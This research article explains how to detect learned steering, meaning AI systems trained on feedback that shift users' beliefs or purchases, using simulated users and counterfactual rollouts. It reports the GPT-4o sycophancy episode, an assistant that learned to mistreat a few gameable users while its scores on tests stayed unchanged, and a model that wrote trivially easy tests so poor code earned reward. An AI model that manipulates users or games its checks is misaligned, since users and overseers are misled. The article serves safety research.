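# Detecting learned steering with simulated users and counterfactual rollouts

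## What does it mean for a system to have learned to steer?

Learned steering is behaviour that changes a system's users or surroundings in a particular direction, and that training reinforced because the change raised the system's score. It can arise wherever developers train an AI system on what happens after it acts. A video site that trains its recommender on viewing time may end up with one that finds what people already like, or one that shifts their tastes towards whatever keeps them watching longest, since both increase viewing time. Researchers try to tell the two apart using small artificial environments, simulated users, and experiments on people. In almost all of these methods, they compare what happened with the system to what would have happened without it, or after different training.

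Companies do train on such signals. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, though the update also included several other changes. A count of thumbs-up clicks cannot show whether the model had learned to change its users or only to please them as they were.

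### An assistant scored by thumbs-up

Suppose a customer is using a shopping assistant to choose a laptop for email and films. She has about 500 euros and is looking at two models, one for 450 and one for 900. She and the assistant exchange several messages, and after each reply she may click thumbs-up.

The assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next reply from the conversation so far. In a language model, the trained network is the rule. It assigns a probability to every possible reply, so the same question can get different answers. The *reward* is the number that scores a reply, here 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for none. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. In OpenAI's description, developers have the model write responses to a prompt, rate them, and update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones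 less likely. A *rollout* is one complete conversation, from the customer's first question to the last reply.

A thumbs-up is a loose proxy for good advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward in this kind of training as at best a proxy for the real objective. Training often adds a second proxy because few users click anything. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages, so Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a separate model to predict hearts and used its predictions as the reward.

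Developers also decide how many steps of reward count when training judges a choice. That number is the *training horizon*, H. Training then tries to raise the expected sum of rewards over it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy and r_t is the reward at step t. Many developers instead use a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of rewards with each later step, as in the survey *RLHF* (2025). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, as with a horizon of one.

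Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each reply that compares the two laptops even-handedly has a 60% chance of earning a thumbs-up. If the assistant instead opens by casting doubt on cheap laptops, that first reply has only a 30% chance, because few people like hearing that their budget is wrong. But a worried customer is easy to please with the more expensive model, so each later reply has an 80% chance. The unsettling approach earns fewer expected thumbs-ups than the even-handed one over one turn (0.3 versus 0.6) and over two (1.1 versus 1.2), but more over three (1.9 versus 1.8).

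*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first push because Bob dislikes it, but earns 100 for each later one because by then he approves, so pushing him is worthwhile if the system plans over at least three steps. No choice of horizon is safe in general. A short one would remove this incentive but not the incentive for clickbait, which earns reward immediately and stops being worthwhile only over a longer horizon, when users have lost trust in the recommendations.

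*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of rollouts. A company can release the assistant, gather ratings from real customers, retrain it and release it again, or it can let the assistant talk to *simulated users*, which are programs that play the customer.

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) sorts user simulators into three kinds. Some follow a hand-built agenda, in which a programmer specifies a goal (a light laptop under 500 euros) and rules for what to say next. Anyone can inspect the rules, but writing them takes knowledge of the domain. In studies of recommenders, the hand-written part is often a set of equations, such as one that raises the user's interest in a topic each time an article about it is shown.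 Other simulators are models fitted to records of real users, which requires plenty of data and produces a simulated user whose workings are hard to interpret. The newest are language models. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users, distinguishes language models that are only prompted to act as a customer from those trained further for the role, and cites findings that a prompt alone does not produce a faithful imitation.

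A simulated user can also provide the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained small assistants over multi-turn conversations with a simulator, taking the reward either from a separate judge model or from the simulator itself. When the simulator does the rating, training rewards whatever raises that rating, including behavior that appeals to quirks no person shares.

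### Influence that training selected

Almost anything the assistant writes has some effect on the customer. For example, she learns that the 900-euro laptop has a better screen, and she buys it. Calling this influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues ask "relative to what?" and answer that the comparison is with how the person would have changed without the system. But a single purchase doesn't show a pattern, because the next customer may read the same reply and buy the cheaper laptop.

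Suppose the developers now count 10,000 customers and find that 40% bought the more expensive laptop, compared with 30% of similar customers who had no assistant. This effect has a consistent direction, but training on thumbs-up ratings need not have caused it. The model learned to write from web text, and enthusiasts and sellers write much of the web's text about laptops. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists imitation of human text as one way language models pick up persuasive and manipulative habits. An assistant with such a habit would nudge people towards the more expensive laptop before anyone had rated its replies. This is *incidental influence*, an effect of a system's outputs on people or surroundings that training did not select for.

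For a system to learn to steer, its effect on users must influence its training. Customers who have come to prefer the more expensive laptop click thumbs-up more often, so the replies that changed their preference receive more reward. The next update makes such replies more common, and the next batch of customers shifts further toward that laptop.

The word "because" in the definition excludes effects that training produces without rewarding them. Suppose warm replies earn thumbs-up simply because people like warmth, and warmth also makes people spend more. Training then reinforces the warm replies and spending rises, but the extra spending earned no reward, so it is still incidental. One could check this in a simulation by fixing the customer's ratings so that her choice of laptop no longer affects them, training again, and seeing whether the sales talk still grows.

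The definition requires selection for a practical reason. A habit that produces more thumbs-up, unlike one merely copied from web reviews, can be expected to get stronger as the company goes on training for them. It will also tend to concentrate on the phrases and customers that produce the most.

A system can learn to steer without intending to. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, reserve "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Selection can produce steering without such reasoning or planning. A program with two stock sentences and a setting for how often to use each could learn to steer if one sentence changed customers in a way that earned more clicks and an update rule then made that sentence more frequent. The designers need not intend the steering either, though Carroll and colleagues insist that designers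 remain responsible for the result.

### When an incentive is present, revealed or pursued

A system may benefit from steering without ever learning to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. In the laptop shop, an incentive to unsettle customers is present if unsettled customers give more thumbs-up over a whole conversation. This depends on the customers and the scoring, so the incentive is present before training starts.

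The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*. With a one-turn horizon, the incentive to unsettle customers is hidden, because the opening reply lowers reward and the later gains aren't counted. A three-turn horizon counts those gains and reveals the incentive. Selection between models can also reveal it, even with a one-turn horizon. Suppose the company trains twenty versions of the assistant in parallel and every month replaces the worst few with copies of those that collected the most thumbs-up. A version that unsettles customers by accident will tend to survive. Krueger and colleagues found this kind of effect in toy environments built as unit tests, where an outer round of selection revealed an incentive that the ordinary training method had left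 hidden.

An incentive is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. A revealed incentive may still go unpursued. The training data may contain too few long conversations, the model may never write an unsettling first reply and so never be rewarded for one, or it may learn to flatter instead because flattery is rewarded sooner.

This makes any reassuring test result harder to interpret. If developers look for unsettling replies and find none, the behaviour may not be rewarded, the horizon may be too short to reveal the reward, or the model may need more training. They can lengthen the horizon or add a round of selection without worry only in the first case. Krueger and colleagues also note that hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, so an assistant with no revealed incentive to change anyone's preferences may still change them incidentally. They often prefer this to giving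 the system an incentive to keep preferences fixed, because such a system would also work against changes that come from good arguments and evidence.

### Changing the surroundings

Krueger and colleagues coined *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A crash predictor trained on summer data faces a distributional shift when it is used on snowy roads, but its predictions didn't cause the snow. If the laptop assistant's sales talk drives careful shoppers away, the assistant has caused the shift itself. Next month's customers are easier to please, and the thumbs-up rate rises although nobody has changed their mind. A shift in who turns up is therefore different from a shift in what a given person wants, and either can raise the score.

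People are not the only inputs. A public forecast that an asset will gain value can lead readers to buy it, and the price goes up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the theory of predictions that alter what they predict, including traffic forecasts that fill the very road they described as empty. They split the average error of a new model θ, once it is in use, into two parts:

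$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

Here φ is the model in use until now, θ is the new model, and D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that arise under each. The term before the bracket is the new model's error on D(φ). The bracket is the change in that error when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ) in response to the new model. Suppose a price forecaster's average error would be 10 on today's market, but is 7 once traders have read the forecasts and acted on them. The bracket is then −3, and those 3 points of accuracy came from moving the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to low error learning and steering. The bracket would be the same whether training favoured the forecaster for its effect on traders or the gain was luck, so a negative bracket alone does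 not establish learned steering in the sense defined above.

Detecting steering is a separate task from judging whether it is harmful, because the shift a system causes can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes drivers brake, which prevents the predicted collision and serves the goal of fewer crashes. Learned steering can be just as benign. A tutoring program that developers train on pupils' later marks may learn to steer them towards knowing algebra.

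### Why reading the transcripts is not enough

Someone who suspected the laptop assistant of steering might start by reading its conversations, and would soon find a reply saying that the cheap model is fine for email, but people who keep a laptop for five years rarely regret the better screen. An honest adviser could write that. So could a model that copied the thought from a review, or one in which training had made the sentence more frequent because users gave it a thumbs-up. The words are the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how often earlier versions of the policy wrote them and what feedback they received.

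Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's chatbot whose training differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% with no weight, 2.0% with a moderate weight and 2.8% with a heavy one. In the training data, messages with that word had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people tend to leave hearts as they sign off. A single friendly goodbye seems harmless, and the pattern is visible only when rates are compared across versions. The rates show that training reinforced a habit, but not whether the goodbyes changed any user or whether training favored them only because the prediction model overvalued the word.

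Harm may also affect very few people. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could get positive feedback from them. The assistant learned to treat those users badly and the rest properly, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. A random sample of 100 of its conversations would include two affected users on average, and about one such sample in eight would include none.

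Much larger samples make rare cases easier to find, but they don't show what caused them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up at an above-average rate, which is roughly what we would expect if there were an incentive to steer. But the study had no data on how the same users would have rated a different reply. It also looked at each conversation in isolation, so it would miss a person who drifted over months or regretted a decision a week later.

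The transcripts lack a comparison, but the wrong comparison can also mislead. Before releasing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results favoured the update. OpenAI's A/B tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model could also improve its results on all three by steering its users.

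## Which comparisons separate learned steering from ordinary influence?

A test for learned steering should measure something about the users, such as what they end up buying or believing, rather than their ratings. It should compare this measurement across several *comparison arms*, the sets of runs or people against which researchers measure the tested system's effect. Different arms rule out different innocent explanations for that effect.

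It is hard to compare how a real customer would act with and without the assistant, because nobody can observe both outcomes. Randomised experiments compare group averages instead. In a simulation, a programmer can save the customer's state, run the conversation with one assistant, then restore the state and run it again with another. The rerun is a *counterfactual rollout*, a run from the same starting point in which the assistant is absent, replaced or trained differently.

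### Running the same user twice

Let Y(π, u, s) be the outcome for user u under policy π, for example 1 if she buys a product and 0 if she doesn't. The seed s is a number from which the computer generates all the chance events in the run. The average difference in outcome between two policies is then

$$\Delta(\pi_1,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{u,s}\big[Y(\pi_1,u,s)-Y(\pi_0,u,s)\big]$$

Having no system counts as a policy that never replies. Sharma (2025) uses the same formula with the seed alone in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Illusion of Intervention* that such a difference measures a causal effect only if both arms contain the same population of users. Hand-written simulated users easily meet that condition, but a language model told to play the same customer twice may play two different people.

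The two runs can also branch partway through a conversation. If the fifth message looks suspicious, a researcher can restore the state after the fourth and try a different fifth message. The restored state must include the simulated customer's memory. *CounterPlay* (2026), a study of simulated driving, restores the positions on the road and every driver's memory, then changes one driver's style and lets the others react.

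Two runs from the same state can still end differently by luck. A customer who buys with probability 0.3 may buy in one run and not in the other, even if the assistant wrote identical messages. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on learning from simulated alternatives, notes that sharing a starting state does not align the chance events that follow. To align them, researchers give both runs the same random numbers. With n pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference becomes

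$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{independent}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y(\pi_1),Y(\pi_0)\big)$$

Pairing therefore helps when seeds that give a high outcome in one arm also tend to give a high outcome in the other. It does nothing if the outcomes are unrelated and hurts if they move in opposite directions.

Sharma tried this on a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing a learned tax policy with one that could also pay everyone a basic income. In one version, the payment lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1. Analysing the runs as 22 pairs gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating them as 44 independent runs gave −0.097 to 0.018, which is compatible with no effect. The gain in precision can be far larger when chance has more influence on the outcome.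 *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) reports replays of a simulated fire from 32 saved moments, with and without one agent's firefighting. When the two replays used independent random draws for the fire's spread, the variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger than when they shared draws. Independent draws also made 46.9% of the estimates negative, compared with none under shared draws.

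Two language models can also share random draws. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared draws to reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples. They expect sharing to help when the models are similar, such as fine-tuned versions of one base model. An assistant before and after training on ratings fits that description. The benefit probably shrinks over a long conversation, since one different word early on can lead the two runs to different topics.

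Reusing a seed can also fail without anyone noticing. A program usually takes its random numbers in order from one sequence, so an arm that uses one extra number shifts every later draw. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic in which some people get a placebo vaccine. Checking whether the vaccine worked uses a random number for each recipient, so later infections and recoveries change even though the vaccine does nothing. In the laptop shop, an assistant that wrote longer replies could change a customer's random draws in the same way.

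The remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customer 12, purchase decision, message 5". The placebo also helps check the software, because any difference between the placebo arm and the untreated arm exposes a misaligned draw. Misaligned draws bring back the noise and make it meaningless to say that a particular customer bought something because of the assistant, though they don't bias the average difference Δ.

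### What each comparison arm isolates

The comparison that takes the least compute uses the user's starting state as the baseline. Researchers compare what a customer wants at the end with what she wanted when she arrived. This needs no second run, but it attributes every change to the assistant, including changes that would have happened anyway, for example because her old laptop died in the meantime.

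A run with no assistant accounts for changes that would happen anyway. The difference between that run and one with the assistant is the assistant's total influence, which includes habits the model copied from web text, anything it learned from ratings, and the effect of simply having someone to talk to.

Removing a recommender may leave an empty page, so researchers sometimes replace it with a random policy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use random recommendations to approximate the *natural preference shift*, which is how a user's preferences would change without the tested system. But random recommendations influence people too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a random policy in a simulated news service where users become more interested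 in whatever they see, and preferences still drifted. Comparing a recommender with a random policy therefore isolates the effect of the recommender's choices from the effect of seeing articles at all. Random words from a chatbot would only confuse the customer, so the equivalent baseline might pick at random from a list of sensible replies.

None of these arms shows whether training on outcomes caused the influence. To test that, researchers can compare the assistant with the same model before outcome training. Both versions have the habits learned from web text, so the comparison isolates everything that outcome training added, including side effects that earned no reward.

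To find out which rewards mattered, developers can train a twin of the assistant on a different reward. One such twin learns only from the immediate reward for each reply (γ = 0), so it is not rewarded for unsettling a customer now to please her later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind for a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass, so poor programs earned a high measured reward. A twin trained on one step at a time did not learn to do this, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

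The short-sighted twin has two weaknesses as a comparison arm. First, it can still learn influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, an example from Farquhar and Varma's team. If an assistant and its twin both flattered customers into a purchase, the comparison would show no difference. Second, the twin has no incentive to take honest steps that help only later, such as asking a dull question about the customer's needs before recommending anything, so a difference may partly reflect the assistant's better planning. MONA addresses the second weakness by adding an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to, because multi-step tricks could return when the MONA team let approval depend on outcomes.

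A more specific twin has a reward that is unaffected by changes in the user. In the laptop shop, developers could run the full conversation but use a frozen copy of the customer, with her original preferences, to rate each reply. This "blind" twin trains over the same number of turns and can still get thumbs-ups for clear explanations, but it gets no extra reward for changing what she wants. If the ordinary assistant changes customers more than the blind twin does, the reward for changing them is the likely reason.

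### An invented example with four arms

The numbers in this example are invented. Option X is an extended warranty, and customers who are worried about repairs give more thumbs-ups to an assistant that talks about warranties. Researchers run the same simulated customers through four arms:

| Arm | Share choosing option X | Gap to the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20% | 21 points |
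| Model before outcome training | 26% | 15 points |
| Twin whose reward is blind to the change | 28% | 13 points |
| Assistant after outcome training | 41% | – |

Total influence is 21 points. The untrained model accounts for 6 of these, and outcome training added the other 15. The blind twin received the same amount of training but no reward for making customers worried, and it raised the share by only 2 points over the untrained model. The remaining 13 points appeared only when training rewarded the change, and they are the evidence of learned steering. If the blind twin had also reached 41%, all 15 points would have been incidental influence, but a before-and-after comparison would have given the same result.

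The first subtraction assumes that both arms contain the same customers, that the simulated customers shop realistically when left alone, and that they don't affect one another. If they read each other's reviews, researchers have to rerun the whole shop instead of one customer at a time.

The 15-point difference can be attributed to outcome training only if nothing else differs between the two models, including their instructions and any filters on their replies. OpenAI's April 2025 update would not have met this condition because it combined several changes. Training results also depend on chance, because a model learns only from the replies it happens to generate. Running more customers through one pair of models measures the difference between them more precisely, but only repeated training can show whether the method reliably produces that difference.

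Attributing the 13 points to learned steering requires the strongest assumption, that blinding removed only the reward for the change. A frozen customer cannot learn what a warranty covers, so she may give a low rating to advice that builds on an earlier explanation. Training then rewards the blind twin less for explaining things well, and some of the 13 points may come from good teaching. The difference can also understate the steering. If the frozen copy keeps the customer's preferences but lets her mood vary, the blind twin can still earn some of the reward by worrying her, so it will learn to steer a little too.

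Interactions between causes also complicate the split. Training might make the assistant warmer for reasons unrelated to the incentive, and that warmth might make its sales talk more effective. The subtraction attributes this joint effect to the incentive, although neither the warmth nor the incentive would have produced it alone.

The 13-point difference is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 independently simulated customers in each arm, its 95% confidence interval would be about 4 points either way. Using the same random draws in both arms could reduce that to about 2 points, if every customer who chose X with the blind twin also chose it with the trained assistant.

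### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers working on side effects had already run into the problem of choosing a baseline. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase, because nothing in its reward mentions vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three choices of s′ in small grid worlds, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour).

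When the baseline is the starting state, an agent is penalised for changes that other people make. In one test, an agent had to walk past a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, and scored 0. Under the same two penalties, it scored close to 1 when the baseline was *inaction*, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start.

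The inaction baseline failed in a different test, where the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to be smashed. Krakovna's team call this *offsetting*.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on just its latest move. It produced no offsetting in the vase test, but comparing only the immediate states misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The 2018 paper therefore simulates the future from both states and compares the results.

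Even that does not solve the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it. The paper recommends going back to a baseline of inaction from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that no existing baseline prevents harmful offsetting and still allows useful offsetting, such as closing the door.

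Researchers who only measure steering avoid some of this trouble, because their baseline never enters the reward and the assistant has no incentive to offset anything. But a poor baseline still distorts the measurement. If the baseline is the customer's starting state, a change of mind caused by talking to a friend counts as the assistant's effect. A stepwise comparison can hide gradual persuasion. If the first message worries the customer, the comparison for the second message starts with an already worried customer, and each step may look small. To measure the effect of a whole conversation, both runs should start before the first message.

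Lindner and colleagues raise another difficulty that also applies here. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future, so a large distance from the baseline is weak evidence of steering. A single simulated customer may buy a different laptop because the assistant used one word instead of another. Averaging the signed outcome over many customers helps because changes in opposite directions cancel, leaving any consistent effect.

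### Cutting off influence through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a formal counterpart to the blind twin, starting from a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In the laptop shop, one arrow runs directly from a reply to its rating, because a clear answer pleases the customer without changing her preferences. Another route runs from the reply to her preferences and from there to later ratings. Farquhar and his colleagues ask how much reward the system would get if its actions could affect the reward only by the direct route.

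"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to exploit deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if, roughly, it could use that thing as a means to a higher score. In a causal influence diagram, this is possible only if a path runs from the system's action through that thing to its reward. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation suggests using the same concept to make claims about a system's incentives precise.

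A *path-specific objective* removes that path from training. Up to a constant, it scores a candidate action a by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward from taking action a and then following policy π, calculated as if the delicate state Z had developed as it would have under a default action ā. A warning about expensive repairs would then receive only the thumbs-ups that an unworried customer would give.

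They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path, so it can still respond to the change even though it has no incentive to cause it.

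Developers must decide how the delicate state would have developed by default. The most principled option in the 2022 paper is to simulate a trusted policy and use the resulting preferences. If developers can't simulate the whole system well enough, they can write a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume they stay at their current values. In the simulated news service, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. The simulation, which used a random policy, worked slightly better than the other two.

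Freezing preferences can also reward a system for keeping people as they were. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a user, Charlie, as he was when training began. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, training rewards the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would soon have questioned them on his own. A blind twin rated by customers with frozen preferences may likewise hold people where they started, which would distort the 28% in the invented example. Letting the rating customer's preferences change as they would have by default reduces this problem, but it requires a believable model of that change.

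Experiments on real people can't measure these path-specific effects without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. The ratings would have to respond to the conversation that actually happened, while the customer's preferences responded to the conversation that would have happened by default. Researchers can only approximate this with real people, but a simulator can do it because the programmer controls each quantity separately.

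The news service still changed its readers under path-specific training, because accurate recommendations repeat a topic and repetition increases interest. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state *stable* if side effects that nobody is aiming for are unlikely to be bad, but admit that stability is hard to prove. A recommender with no incentive to change a reader can still radicalise him if the articles that interest him most happen to have that effect. The path-specific system is useful for detection because it shows how much drift remains once the incentive is gone.

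### Is the undisturbed path the right standard?

The main objection is that "without the system" may not describe anything definite. If the shop removed its assistant, the customer might ask a salesperson or another company's chatbot. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that was never deployed, because an agent's mere presence can change how people behave. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) assume that a baseline is given and leave the choice of baseline to later work.

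The undisturbed path isn't necessarily good either. A customer left alone might fall for a misleading advertisement, and an assistant that talked her out of it would be counted as an influence. Doing nothing can be disastrous, as when a car's driving system stops steering on a motorway. Carroll's team knew this when they chose random recommendations in 2022. They wrote that natural preferences would ideally be those of an all-knowing user with full control over how she changes, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

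Krakovna and colleagues answer that a baseline describes what happens by default and isn't meant to be safe or good. Carroll and colleagues use their baselines similarly. They list some preference shifts that they have reason to trust and flag large departures from those shifts for investigation. They accept that this will flag some harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that keeps everyone's tastes fixed.

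This reply works as long as developers use the baseline only to choose what people look at. It is weaker once they train against the baseline, because a penalty treats every departure as bad in proportion to its size. Carroll and colleagues use baselines in both ways in the same paper. Their penalty combines several imperfect standards to avoid relying on any one of them, but it still favours staying close to the chosen paths.

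The objection also matters much more for total influence than for learned steering. In the invented example, replacing the "no assistant" arm with a rival chatbot that led 35% of customers to choose the warranty would cut total influence from 21 points to 6. The 15 points added by training would not change, because they are calculated without the "no assistant" arm. The 13 points would change only if developers had used that arm to decide how the blind twin's customers develop by default.

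A realistic replacement can hide the problem. If the rival had learned from the same kind of ratings, it might also lead 41% of customers to the warranty, so swapping the two would show no effect. A comparison with the blind twin would still show a 13-point difference.

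## Can a toy environment reveal that a learning method exploits its own influence?

Simulated runs are easiest to compare when the researcher wrote every rule by which a system's outputs change its surroundings. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues built two such environments and called them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on a single piece of code. In each test, a learner can score better in the intended way or by changing the environment so that later steps go better. The environments are simple enough that a learner able to exploit its influence should discover how. The tests evaluate the learning method, the procedure that turns scores into changes in the policy, rather than a finished model.

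### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, a program guesses two random numbers at every step, y₁ and y₂. Both have mean zero and the program gets no clues about them. Its loss is the squared error, so the best honest guess is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ depends on a hidden switch, s:

$$y_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\,s_t\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat y_2>0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

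The hat marks a prediction. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the switch turns off, and at the next step y₁ is exactly 0 and easy to predict. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets. The version here follows its formal definition.)

Predicting a value c for y₂ gives an expected squared error of 1 + c², so a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error compared with a guess of 0. It also reduces the expected error on y₁ by σ² one step later, so it lowers the total whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² were 1, a program that always guessed 0 for both numbers would have an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that always guessed slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ would have about 1.25.

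Ordinary training should not learn to exploit this opportunity. Gradient descent moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made, which for y₂ means towards 0 on average. The incentive to do otherwise exists, but the gradient does not reflect it because the reduction in error comes one step later and on the other number.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

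The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next reward by 1, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating yields more discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

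Cooperation is harmless in this environment, but it stands for giving up reward now to put the surroundings into a state that yields more reward later, as the laptop assistant did when it unsettled its customer. The agent cannot see its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, adjusts that number to favour actions that brought more reward.

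### Selection among copies

Trained in the ordinary way, learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a method for tuning many learners at once. It works as follows:

1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, T, called the interval, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The method scores every learner. In the unit tests, the score was the reward (or the negative loss) on the last step of the interval.
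3. Copies of learners from the best 20% replace the worst 20%. A copy includes the learned parameters as well as settings such as the learning rate.
4. The method changes the settings slightly at random, and training resumes.

The inner learners still had γ = 0 and the same reward. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates a lot by chance, and short intervals give selection more opportunities to copy it.

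Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that selection optimises over a longer period than the learner does, because moves early in an interval affect the score at its end. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The REINFORCE layer also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1. Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, so a longer period cannot be the whole explanation.

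The other mechanism is correlation. A learner's reward depends on its previous move, which was probably the same as its current one, so cooperators tend to score well because they have just cooperated. In an example from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over a second agent. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The copy then replaces the original, leaving two defectors. A defector earns 1/2 for only one step in any copy of the environment, so if we extend the example by another step, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

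### Mistaking a habit for a good choice

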